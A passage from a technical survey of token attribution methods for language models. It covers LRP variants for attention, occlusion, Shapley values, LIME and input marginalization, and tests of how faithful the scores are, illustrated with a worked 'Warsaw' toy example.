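The approximation also has a constant term, the "hidden bias", which absorbs the relevance not assigned to the logits. Achtibat and colleagues defend this term by noting that a softmax over N zeros returns 1/N rather than zero. Some of the softmax's output therefore does not come from its input, so some relevance should remain in the bias term.

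Suppose an attention head gives the positions of "Warsaw" and "Paris" logits of 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The values at those positions are 1 and 0, so the output is 0.88, and its relevance is 1. CP-LRP assigns all of this relevance to the value at "Warsaw". AttnLRP assigns 0.5 to that value and 0.5 to its attention weight. Only 0.12 of the weight's 0.5 passes through the softmax to a query and a key, which share it, and the hidden bias absorbs the other 0.38. The AttnLRP token scores therefore add up to 0.62 instead of 1.

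The relevance scores also change when the same constant is added to every logit, even though this has no effect on the model. Raising logits of 2 and 0 to 3 and 1 leaves the weights the same but changes the relevance of the two logits from 0.12 and 0 to 0.18 and −0.06.

| Step | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights × values | all to the values | half to each |
| Softmax | no relevance | Taylor rule with hidden bias |
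| Queries × keys | no relevance | half to each |
| LayerNorm | identity rule | identity rule |

Both methods use the same rule for LayerNorm, though Achtibat and colleagues derive it from a Taylor approximation around zero instead of the actual input. The theory allows either reference point, but they chose zero because using the actual input leaves almost no relevance to pass on.

Ali and colleagues want strict conservation, so, according to Achtibat and colleagues, they argue that a linear decomposition of a nonlinear function should normally exclude a constant term. Achtibat and colleagues agree for products and normalisation, which return zero when their inputs are zero, but not for the softmax. Two earlier methods enforced conservation in the softmax by spreading the constant's share of relevance evenly over the logits or by applying the identity rule. Both can assign relevance to a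 logit that is exactly zero, which makes the scores explode because the ε-rule at the next step down divides by a number close to zero.

They demonstrate this on Llama 2 7B with a Wikipedia text about Mount Everest and a question about how high climbers got in 1922. They score how relevant each input token is to the "3" that follows "8," in the answer. Under the two older softmax rules, relevance values reach magnitudes of 10^15 and the heat maps look like random noise, while values under CP-LRP and AttnLRP stay between −4 and 4. AttnLRP marks the correct token in the passage most strongly. CP-LRP assigns much of its relevance to the marker at the start of the sequence and some to unrelated words such as "attracts". The example shows why stability matters, but one heat map is not enough to tell whether AttnLRP or CP-LRP is more faithful, since the model may really have used the other tokens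 that CP-LRP highlights.

A broader test on the same model supports AttnLRP. Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens with zeros, once in ascending order of score and once in descending order, and measured the average gap in the model's output between the two orders. A larger gap is better. For predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles, CP-LRP scored 7.85. Using AttnLRP's rules in the attention layers alone raised this to 9.49, and using them throughout the model raised it to 10.93. For classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the three scores were 1.72, 2.09 and 2.50.

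The further gain outside attention comes from how relevance is divided in other products. Llama 2's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately between attention steps, multiply the output of one branch by a gate from another, much as an LSTM does. Ali and colleagues did not cover this case, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to it by holding the gate constant, which gives the gate no relevance, and compared that with splitting relevance equally between the gate and the other branch. The equal split did better in Llama 2, which is also evidence on the older question of whether LSTM gates should receive relevance.

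On a standard image transformer, they suggest skipping the softmax rule if speed matters. The gap there was 6.19 for AttnLRP and 6.06 for CP-LRP when both used the γ-rule, which reduces noise by giving positive contributions extra weight. Both approaches remain in use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes DAVE, another 2026 method, as holding attention weights fixed, like CP-LRP. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to score tokens in models that process several kinds of input.

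### Relevance for word order

Attention by itself does not account for word order, so a transformer needs separate information about each token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, observe that earlier LRP methods had no way to assign relevance to this information. They redefine the input as token-position pairs and score both parts of each pair.

For models like BERT, which add a position vector P to the token's embedding E, the ε-rule for sums is enough. If z = P + E has the relevance R(z), then for each entry

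R(P) = P · R(z) / (P + E + ε)

Scoring E alone would leave out this share and break conservation.

Llama and many other recent models use rotary encoding instead. In every layer, it rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position, so that their dot product reflects the distance between two tokens. The rotation is a matrix multiplication, so AttnLRP's product rule applies. The rotation at each position receives half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. CP-LRP sends no relevance to queries or keys, so it cannot assign any to the rotations. The final token score is the positive relevance of the embedding plus the positive relevance of the position in every layer.

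Bakish and colleagues tested the method, PA-LRP, on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3 8B. They measured how well the highest-scoring tokens restore the model's output, and the result rose from 0.365 with AttnLRP to 0.377 with PA-LRP. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia, the result barely changed, from 0.559 to 0.562. A second measure, an error where lower is better, fell from 66.4 to 61.3 on the multiple-choice questions.

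Position scores alone did almost as well as the combination, with 0.374 and 61.0. Bakish and colleagues take this as a sign that position carries a lot of relevance. But the relevance of a rotated query or key depends on both the position and the word there, so "position only" scores may include a good deal of information about words. Dropping negative values also means that the final scores no longer conserve the output and that a heat map of them cannot show evidence against an answer.

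### Rules for operations instead of layers

Most LRP software attaches these rules to whole building blocks, such as an attention layer, so a model design with a new kind of block needs new code. AttnLRP's library, for example, needs a modified copy of each model design it supports.

In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) instead attach rules to basic operations such as addition, matrix multiplication and softmax. Deep learning software already records every operation of the forward pass in a graph to compute gradients. Their method, DynamicLRP, follows this graph backwards and applies a relevance rule at each step. New model designs mostly recombine the same operations, so a limited set of rules covers many of them.

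The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients, and LRP sometimes needs others. For an addition c = a + b, both slopes are 1 whatever the values of a and b, so the software stores neither value, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance of c. DynamicLRP then creates a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds an operation that stored a value. From that value it recomputes a and b, divides the relevance, and applies the rules for the steps it passed on the way. Residual connections, which carry a vector around a layer and add it back afterwards, can leave two branches each unable to proceed until the other does. In that case the search may run ahead of the normal order. Each operation still passes on its relevance only once, so the running time grows with model size as it does for an ordinary backward pass.

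DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in the computation graphs of 15 models. The models included BERT-like readers, Llama 3.2 1B, speech models and Mamba, a language model without attention. On an image transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP in a removal test and processed 9.7 images per second to AttnLRP's 6.0, but it used 1.6 GB of memory compared with 0.96 GB.

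A method can have a rule for a step without that rule being the right one. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias split relevance in proportion to the terms' absolute values. If a = 3 and b = −1, the ε-rule gives them 1.5 and −0.5 times the relevance of their sum, which marks b as working against the result. The absolute rule gives them 0.75 and 0.25 times, which no longer marks b as working against it. Transformers add vectors at every residual connection, so this choice could affect the sign of many token scores.

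With this method, a developer doesn't have to write code for a new model's design, but still has to choose between the two treatments of attention by deciding how the model's products and softmax steps should share relevance. Lee and Millan Arias used AttnLRP's rules for Flan-T5 but not for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. On the image transformer, they skipped the softmax and sent relevance only through the last product in each attention layer.

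## How do occlusion-based methods score tokens?

Occlusion needs no rules for products or softmax steps, because it treats the network as a black box. Software removes a token, runs the model again and records how far the output falls. For an output f, an input x and a token i, the leave-one-out score is

s_i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

Occlusion uses only the model's outputs, so it works when a developer has no access to the weights or gradients. It also satisfies implementation invariance, since two networks that compute the same function give the same outputs. The hard part is deciding what counts as removing a token, because a language model always needs some text as input.

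### Ways to remove a token

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways to remove a word from the input. The simplest is to delete it. Every later token then moves up one position, and the meaning of the text may change. For example, deleting "born" from "Where was Marie Curie born?" leaves "Where was Marie Curie?", a normal question about something else.

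Setting the token's embedding to zeros keeps the other tokens in place, but the zero vector doesn't correspond to any word. One can also substitute a special token, such as BERT's mask token or the token for unknown words. BERT learns to handle masks during pretraining, but the data used to fine-tune it for a task such as question answering usually contains none. Another method leaves the token in the text but blocks attention to it, so that no other position can use it. One can also average the model's output over words that could plausibly fill the gap.

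Occlusion methods for extractive readers usually replace a token with the mask token. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022) scores tokens this way for readers based on BERT and RoBERTa, taking the change in the start score as the token's relevance. On 100 questions that compare two things, averaging the changes in the start and end scores ranked the tokens very similarly to using the start score alone.

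### Logit or probability?

The change in the answer's logit and the change in its probability can rank tokens in opposite orders. In the earlier case, "Warsaw" has a logit of 3 and "Paris" a logit of 1. Removing token A lowers both logits by 2, perhaps because A shows that the answer should be a city. Removing token B raises the logit of "Paris" from 1 to 2 and leaves "Warsaw" at 3.

| Removed token | Logit of "Warsaw" | Logit of "Paris" | Probability of "Warsaw" | Score by logit | Score by probability |
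|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | – | – |
| A | 1 | −1 | 0.88 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.15 |

Token A supports both cities equally, so it affects only the logit, while Token B counts against "Paris", so it affects only the probability.

Arras and colleagues compared logit and probability scores on their film review classifier. They took sentences that the network had misclassified and removed up to three words from each, starting with those that scored lowest for the correct class. Removing words chosen by logit scores improved accuracy only half as much as removing those chosen by probability scores. When they started from correctly classified sentences and removed the highest-scoring words, the two versions did almost equally well. So the choice seems to matter most for finding words that count against an answer. However, the test favours the probability version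 because it measures nearly the same thing as the probability scores.

Some researchers use the log-odds, log₂(p/(1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability. The log-odds give more weight to changes near 0 and 1. A fall in p from 0.999 to 0.99 lowers the log-odds by 3.3, while the larger fall from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers them by only 0.6. With only two possible answers, the log-odds are proportional to the difference between the answers' logits, so they give a contrastive score.

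### One run per token

For n tokens, leave-one-out takes n + 1 forward passes, one for the complete text and one for each removed token. A 500-token passage needs 501 forward passes, while LRP needs one forward and one backward pass. Each pass also takes longer on a longer text, and Arras and colleagues state that for recurrent networks, the computation occlusion requires grows with the square of the text's length. The passes are independent, so software can run many in parallel, which reduces the running time but not the total computation.

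### When another token holds the output up

In the Warsaw example, removing either "born" lowers f from 3 to 1, so each "born" gets a leave-one-out score of 2. Removing either "Warsaw" leaves f unchanged, so each "Warsaw" scores 0, even though removing both lowers f by 1.

Gradient×input gives the same four scores as leave-one-out, because f = 2qc + (r1 + r2 − r1·r2) is linear in each variable separately. The two methods can differ on a real network, which is not linear in this way. For f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, gradient×input gives 0 and leave-one-out gives 1. Occlusion can therefore detect a token whose effect has levelled off, but it still misses a token if another one provides the same evidence.

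Long passages have more room for such repetition. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) tested a BERT model on MultiRC, a multiple-choice reading test with about 300 tokens per example. Deleting a single token lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, from 69.1%. Single deletions therefore rarely change the answer, but this doesn't prove repetition, since most tokens in a long text may be irrelevant.

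One remedy is to remove several tokens together. Removing both "born" tokens causes a drop of 2 points and removing both mentions of Warsaw causes a drop of 1, which adds up to the full 3. However, this requires knowing which tokens belong together. Trying every pair takes a lot of compute, since a 500-token passage contains 124,750 pairs. Removing whole sentences takes much less, with 21 forward passes for a passage of 20 sentences, and it catches repetition within a sentence. But if the two mentions of Warsaw are in different sentences, neither sentence gets credit for naming the city.

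### Shapley values

Shapley values, which Achtibat and colleagues used to divide relevance within a single product, can also divide a whole model's output. A token's Shapley value is then its average contribution over all the orders in which the tokens could be added to an empty text.

The four tokens in the Warsaw example can be added in 24 orders. The "born" in the question adds 2 points if the "born" in the passage is already there and nothing if it isn't. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the average is 1, and the same holds for the "born" in the passage. The first mention of Warsaw adds 1 point if it is added before the second and nothing if it is added after, so it averages 0.5, as does the second mention. The values 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 3, because in every order the contributions sum to the difference in score between the full text and the empty text.

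Written as a formula, the Shapley value of token i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S with i) − f(S)], summed over all sets S of the other tokens

where f(S) is the output when only the tokens in S are present and |S| is their number. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

An exact calculation needs the output for every possible set of tokens, which is 16 sets for four tokens and about 3 × 10^150 for 500. In practice, one samples a limited number of token orders. With 100 random orders, the estimate for each "born" in the example would typically be off by about 0.1. For a 500-token passage, 100 orders would take about 50,000 forward passes.

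Sharing the credit also loses information. Two unrelated tokens that each add 0.5 points would get the same Shapley values as the two mentions of Warsaw, even though removing one of the unrelated tokens would lower the output and removing one "Warsaw" does not. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) cites an argument by Gosiewska and Biecek that scores forced to add up to the prediction do not faithfully capture how inputs interact. The leave-one-out score is better for finding out what would happen if a particular word were missing, while Shapley values are better for finding all the words that could have supported the answer.

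### LIME

LIME, the best-known surrogate method, also removes many tokens at once. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, describe a version for text:

1. Pick a random number between zero and the number of words in the text.
2. Remove that many words at random and record the model's logit for the answer.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the logit from which words are present. The weight of each word is its score.

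Chiang and Lee drop the sign of the weights, which shows whether a word supports the answer or counts against it. The amount of computation depends on the number of altered copies, which the user chooses. Pham and colleagues used 1,000 per example.

Fitting the regression to all 16 combinations in the Warsaw example again gives weights of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The fit is not perfect, since the regression predicts 2.75 for the full text instead of 3. LIME weights and Shapley values can differ. Suppose an answer gets 1 point only if three particular tokens are all present. The Shapley values are 1/3 each, but a regression on all eight combinations gives each token a weight of 1/4, because the other two are both present in only a quarter of the copies.

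| Method | Passes (forward + backward) | Sign | Each "born" | Each "Warsaw" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | (n + 1) + 0 | yes | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Shapley values, exact | 2ⁿ + 0 | yes | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| LIME, k altered copies | k + 0 | yes | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |

The LIME scores in the table come from the fit to all 16 combinations, and random copies would give slightly different weights.

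### Texts with holes

Removing a token may lower the output because the remaining text is odd, even if the token carried no evidence. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020), a classifier gave the film review sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890. The comma carries no information about the film, so the padding probably caused the drop.

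Harbecke and Alt imagine a classifier that treats all ungrammatical text as negative. Removing almost any word from "It's a masterpiece" would lower the positive score, so almost every word would seem to matter. Removing words from a negative review would change little, so none would seem to matter. In both cases, the scores would mostly reflect how the model handles grammar rather than which words carry the sentiment.

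Arras and colleagues found a similar problem in small LSTMs that had learned to add or subtract two numbers in a longer sequence. Leave-one-out assigned the two numbers over 99% of the relevance for addition but only 25% for subtraction. They suggest this is probably because the subtraction networks were trained only on sequences with both numbers present and did not work properly when one was missing.

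Hase and colleagues think that this objection needs a stronger argument. They accept that, for one trained model, replacing a token clearly caused the output to fall. But they argue that training never taught the model how to respond to the replacement. They imagine a BERT classifier trained on single words. Masking the word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in training. The model's output for it depends largely on chance, such as the model's random initial weights, yet every word's score includes this output. People expect importance scores to reflect what a model learned from data, so they would misread such scores.

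One way to prepare a model for occluded texts is to include them in its training data. Each training example gets an additional copy that keeps between 5% and 50% of the tokens, chosen at random, and has the same correct label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six text classification datasets. The method can't be used to explain an existing model, because retraining produces a different one.

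### Filling the gap with likely words

If the trouble is the hole, one can fill it with words that fit. Harbecke and Alt and Kim and colleagues both do this with BERT, which estimates how likely each word w is in the gap given the rest of the text. The output "without" the token is then a weighted average:

f(x without token i) ≈ Σ p(w | rest of the text) · f(x with w in place of token i), summed over words w

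Harbecke and Alt replace each token with 100 words sampled from BERT's predictions and score the token by the resulting difference in the classifier's probability. In the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", the replacements for "forced" included "warm" and "beautiful", which changed the classifier's prediction from negative to positive. "Forced" therefore got a high score, while the other methods they compared, including deletion, gave it little relevance.

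Across whole datasets, the correlation between Harbecke and Alt's scores and those from deletion was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging grammar. How one fills the gap clearly affects the scores. We can't tell from these correlations which scores are more faithful, and Harbecke and Alt don't regard their experiments as exhaustive. They also warn that a language model may produce words that are grammatical but make no sense for the task.

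Kim and colleagues call their version input marginalization. It uses log-odds and in principle tries all 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary. To save time, they skip words with a likelihood below 0.00001. This left an average of 791 words per gap in their film reviews, and the scores correlated at 0.9999 with those from the full vocabulary.

| Method | Runs of the model for 500 tokens |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 501 |
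| Harbecke and Alt, 100 samples per token | about 50,000 |
| Input marginalization, 791 words per token | about 395,000 |
| Input marginalization, full vocabulary | about 15 million |

BERT also has to run once per gap to estimate the likelihoods. If Harbecke and Alt's method samples the same word more than once for a gap, that word needs only one run, so the method can take fewer runs than the table shows. Pham and colleagues tried only the ten most likely words per gap, which would take about 5,000 runs. On MultiRC, those ten words covered 92% of the total likelihood on average.

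Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalization improves on plain deletion. Kim and colleagues had reported that it worked better than replacing words with zeros or the unknown-word token, but their test also used BERT to replace words, which favours their method. In tests without this bias, deletion did about as well or better. On MultiRC, for example, deletion scores matched the sentences people marked as important more closely, with an F1 score of 0.23 against 0.09 for input marginalization. F1 measures overlap from 0 to 1, so neither method did well on this test of plausibility.

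A flaw in the method explains part of the result. BERT often ranks the original word as the most likely one for the gap, and putting that word back changes nothing. If BERT gives the original word a likelihood of 0.98, the other words contribute only 0.02 of the average, so the token's score, measured as a difference in probability, can't exceed 0.02, however much the model relied on that word. In the phrase "hot air balloons", BERT gave each of the three words a likelihood above 0.96. On MultiRC, it predicted the missing word correctly about 65% of the time.

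In the Warsaw example, suppose BERT gives "born" a likelihood of 0.9 in both gaps and any other word breaks the match. Each "born" would then score 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 instead of 2. The two mentions of Warsaw would still score zero, because replacing one leaves the other in place.

How much information a word adds to the text is different from how much the model used the word. The low scores for predictable words could be defended as measures of added information, and Harbecke and Alt interpret their scores as the value of the information that a word adds for the model. But when Pham and colleagues gave the final layer of a classifier random weights, the scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero, so these scores depended on BERT's predictions and hardly at all on the classifier.

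Filling gaps seems more useful when a method removes many words at once. LIME removes half the words on average from each altered copy of a text, and the MultiRC model's accuracy fell by 17.9 points on such texts. Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill all the gaps in LIME's copies with its most probable predictions. On film reviews, the resulting scores did slightly but consistently better in tests that retrain the classifier without the top-scoring words, but they did not match human judgements of which words were important any better.

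## How can a set of token scores be tested?

In the Warsaw example, we know the formula and can check any score by hand. We have no such formula for a real question answering model, so we test for an effect that should follow if the scores are faithful, such as a large drop in the output when the top-scoring tokens are removed. The result depends on the test, and Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

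### Removing tokens in order

A removal test ranks the tokens by score, removes them step by step and records the output after each step. If the most relevant tokens go first, the output should fall quickly, so a low average is better. If the least relevant go first, the output should stay high for as long as possible, so a high average is better. Researchers often report the area over the curve, which is the average fall from the original output:

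(1/n) Σ [f(x) − f(x without the top k tokens)], summed over k = 1 to n

In the Warsaw example, gradient×input, integrated gradients (IG), LRP with an equal split, leave-one-out and Shapley values all rank the two "born" tokens above the two mentions of Warsaw. The table compares this order with another.

| Order of removal | Score after each step | Mean | Area over the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| "born" in the question, "born" in the passage, both "Warsaw" | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
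| "born" in the question, both "Warsaw", "born" in the passage | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The second order counts as better, although leave-one-out gives the "born" in the passage 2 points and each "Warsaw" 0. Once "born" is removed from the question, the match is broken, so removing "born" from the passage changes nothing. Leave-one-out measures each token's effect with all the others in place, while in a removal test each token's effect depends on which tokens have already been removed.

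When the least relevant tokens are removed first, a higher mean score indicates a better ranking. Reversing the first order leaves scores of 3, 2, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1.25, the highest that any order can achieve. Reversing the second order removes the "born" in the passage first and leaves scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Achtibat and colleagues used the gap between the means for the two directions to compare versions of LRP. The gap is 0.5 for the first ranking and zero for the second, so the first ranking does better by this measure, although the second does better when the test only removes the most relevant tokens first.

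The test also ignores the size of the scores. The leave-one-out scores of 2, 2, 0 and 0 and the Shapley values of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give the same order and therefore the same curve, so a removal test can't show which set divides the credit better.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, use two removal measures. Both apply to a rationale, a set of tokens r that is meant to explain the prediction. If m(x) is the probability of the model's predicted answer, then

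comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model's confidence fell when the rationale was removed. A low sufficiency score is good because the rationale alone gives the model nearly the same confidence as the full text.

To turn token scores into a rationale, one can take the top-scoring tokens, up to the average length of the rationales that people marked in the same dataset. DeYoung and colleagues also average the measures over several cut-offs, so that the result doesn't depend on a single length:

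[1/(|B| + 1)] · Σ [m(x) − m(x without r_k)], summed over k = 0 to |B|

Here B is a set of five cut-offs, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The set r_k contains the tokens up to the k-th cut-off, and r_0 is empty.

For the Warsaw example, the score f can stand in for the probability:

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "born" in the question | 2 | 3 |
| both "born" | 2 | 1 |
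| both "born" and one "Warsaw" | 2 | 0 |
| all four tokens | 3 | 0 |

The three-token rationale has perfect sufficiency but misses a second mention of Warsaw, which only its comprehensiveness reveals. The word "born" in the question is as comprehensive on its own as those three tokens, so only its sufficiency shows how much it leaves out.

For question answering, the test's results also depend on which tokens it may remove. In their experiments on datasets such as BoolQ, which has yes/no questions, Hase and colleagues never remove the question, because it determines what the model must look for. Their results therefore show how well a method ranks passage tokens, but not whether it gives a high score to an important question word such as "born".

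### Agreement with human rationales

ERASER also contains rationales, which are snippets that people marked as supporting the correct answer. For methods that score each token, DeYoung and colleagues rank the tokens from highest score to lowest and measure agreement with the rationales by the area under the precision–recall curve. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of tokens so far that people marked, and recall is the share of all marked tokens found so far. The area is 1 if every marked token ranks above every unmarked one.

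The table shows their results for a BERT-based model on MultiRC and on CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

| Scores | MultiRC: agreement | MultiRC: comprehensiveness | CoS-E: agreement | CoS-E: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.606 | 0.080 |
| Gradients | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.585 | 0.124 |
| LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | 0.544 | 0.223 |
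| Random | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.594 | 0.072 |

On both datasets, the three methods rank in opposite order on the two measures. On CoS-E, LIME's scores agree with people less than random scores do, yet LIME has the highest comprehensiveness. DeYoung and colleagues take such results as a sign that attention may be plausible without being faithful.

Agreement with human rationales measures only plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue. The model in the table chose the correct answer to only 48.7% of the CoS-E questions. For the rest, the words that people marked support an answer that the model didn't give.

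The rationales also depend on how researchers collect them. Chiang and Lee report that none of the seven ERASER datasets includes details of both the annotators' qualifications and their instructions. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to mark important words in 100 CoS-E questions and 100 film review sentences. Among workers with an approval rate above 80%, about 17% of the CoS-E annotations had no marked words, even though the instructions said such work would be rejected. With a minimum approval rate of 95%, that share fell to 1.7%, but some workers still marked only the first word or apparently random ones.

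Chiang and Lee then selected reliable workers and varied the instructions. Workers marked 21% of the words in the film reviews when asked which words would lower their confidence if removed, and 45% when shown examples with long phrases marked. The instructions also changed which method scored higher on plausibility, measured by Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance. IG scored 0.47 with the removal instructions and 0.34 with the long examples, while the gradient norm scored 0.42 and 0.41.

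*Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that doesn't need marked words. People saw only the 5 to 40 top-scoring words of a text and guessed its category. On film reviews, their weighted accuracy was 82.3% with words chosen by IG, 42.9% with random words and 39.0% with words chosen by LIME. In ERASER, however, LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on film reviews. The two studies used different models and datasets, but their results are consistent with the idea that the words a model relies on may not help a person much in guessing the answer. The guessing test measures how informative the words are to people, not how faithful they are to the model.

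### Do removal tests favour occlusion?

LIME may score high on comprehensiveness because, like the test, it removes words and records the output, rather than because its scores are faithful. Gradient methods don't remove words. Kim and colleagues' test of input marginalization favoured their own method in a similar way.

Hase and colleagues searched directly for the set of tokens with the best test result. Their parallel local search starts from ten random sets and keeps any change that improves the result. They also tried a random search, which draws many sets and keeps the best one. Each method was limited to about 1,000 forward and backward passes. On BoolQ with a standard BERT model, comprehensiveness was 16.8 percentage points for IG, 52.0 for LIME, 55.8 for random search and 72.8 for local search.

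Neither search computes a score for each token, yet both did better than LIME. Methods evidently do better on this test when they optimise the quantity it measures. This is fine if we want to know which words the model's confidence depends on, and Hase and colleagues recommend such a search for models trained to handle missing tokens. But the ranking doesn't show which method best describes how the model combined its evidence, because methods for dividing credit weren't designed to maximise the effect of removing tokens.

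### Inputs the model has never seen

Removal tests also share occlusion's problem with unfamiliar inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that when accuracy falls after a removal, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliar look of the input. They tested this on an image classifier with 76.68% accuracy. Replacing a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a new model trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed was therefore still there, and the original model failed largely because it had never seen such images.

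For text models, the size of the problem depends on how one removes a token. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five ways and compared how accurate BERT and RoBERTa remained. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with the mask token or blocked attention to them. For BERT on short film reviews, zero embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. Since the removed tokens were the same, the difference must come from what replaced them.

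Hase and colleagues conclude that chance affects the test results just as it affects occlusion scores. They also found that a model's training can strongly affect its results. On BoolQ, random search reached a comprehensiveness of 55.8 with a standard model but only 31.6 with a model that had seen texts with missing tokens during training. They explain that when inputs are unfamiliar to a model, it is easier to find a set of tokens whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. The standard model's higher score therefore doesn't mean its explanations are better.

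### Retraining after removal

In a test called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), Hooker and colleagues remove the top-scoring inputs from every training and test example, train a new model on what is left and measure its accuracy. If accuracy falls further than after random removals, the top-scoring inputs were probably informative to the original model. By this test, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random scores on images.

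Retraining the model after removing features can expose a bad ranking, as a test on an artificial dataset showed. Only 4 of the dataset's 16 features carry information, and the worst possible ranking puts those four last. When the researchers removed features in this order without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which made the ranking look good. Once they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

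But ROAR evaluates a different model from the one the scores explain. Suppose a question-answering model relies on "born" to answer questions about birthplaces. A new model trained without that word might learn to use "native of" instead and do just as well. The result would show that the data contain a substitute, but not whether the original model used "born".

Repeated evidence causes a similar difficulty. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example of a review that says "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the scores mark only "great", a new model can still learn the sentiment from "liked". Accuracy then stays high even if the scores were faithful to the original model.

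Their solution, Recursive ROAR, computes new scores with the retrained model after each round of removals. Once "great" is gone, a faithful method should give "liked" a high score, so the next round removes it. On one set of long medical records with many repetitions, gradient scores passed only this recursive version of the test.

Computing new scores also helps in the Warsaw example, even without retraining, because it can separate two methods that a single ranking could not. After the question loses its "born", IG gives the other "born" a score of 0 and each "Warsaw" 0.5. Removing the highest-scoring tokens next would remove both mentions of Warsaw, which leads to the better mean of 0.5. Leave-one-out gives all three remaining tokens a score of 0, so the next removal is arbitrary.

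Madsen and colleagues summarise each test in one number, the area between the accuracy curves for random and score-based removal, divided by the largest possible area. They compared attention and three gradient-based methods on eight datasets, including three simple question answering tasks. They tested all four methods with an LSTM, and the gradient-based methods with RoBERTa as well. No method was consistently best. IG took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients, and they found the extra computation rarely worthwhile.

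Retraining takes a lot of computation because every method and every step needs its own model, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to be difficult for large language models. It also tests a method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the scores for a particular answer are right. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a 2023 critique of the test, notes that ROAR is widely used but that which measure is best is still disputed.

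### Training the model for the test

Instead of training new models for each test, researchers can train the original model on texts with missing tokens, as Hase and colleagues did. This raised its accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of what replaced the missing tokens then hardly mattered. Researchers can then test the scores for a single answer on the model that gave it.

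*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses a similar approach, masked fine-tuning. Its test masks the top-scoring tokens in batches, for example 10% at a time. After each batch, it recomputes the scores and checks whether the masked text still resembles the training data. The scores count as faithful only if the model does worse than it does after random masking. The paper argues that occlusion scores are valid only for a model trained in this way. Like the training used by Hase and colleagues, masked fine-tuning can't help with a model that is already in use.

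The 2026 proposal in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes this kind of training part of the definition of faithfulness. Scores are faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions, such as masking single tokens, and a tolerance ξ. They have to meet two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within ξ. If Δ is the measured change in the logit and Δ̂ is the change predicted from the scores alone, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ.
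- **Validity:** the model's training prepared it for the altered inputs. If the test masks tokens, the model must have seen masked texts in training.

By this definition, gradients tend to fail on agreement because they measure only the effect of tiny changes, and occlusion with zeros or random tokens fails on validity.

The Warsaw example shows why the set of interventions matters. Suppose we predict the effect of removing several tokens by adding up their scores:

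| Removed tokens | Measured fall | Predicted by leave-one-out | Predicted by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| one "born" | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| both "born" | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| one "Warsaw" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| both "Warsaw" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

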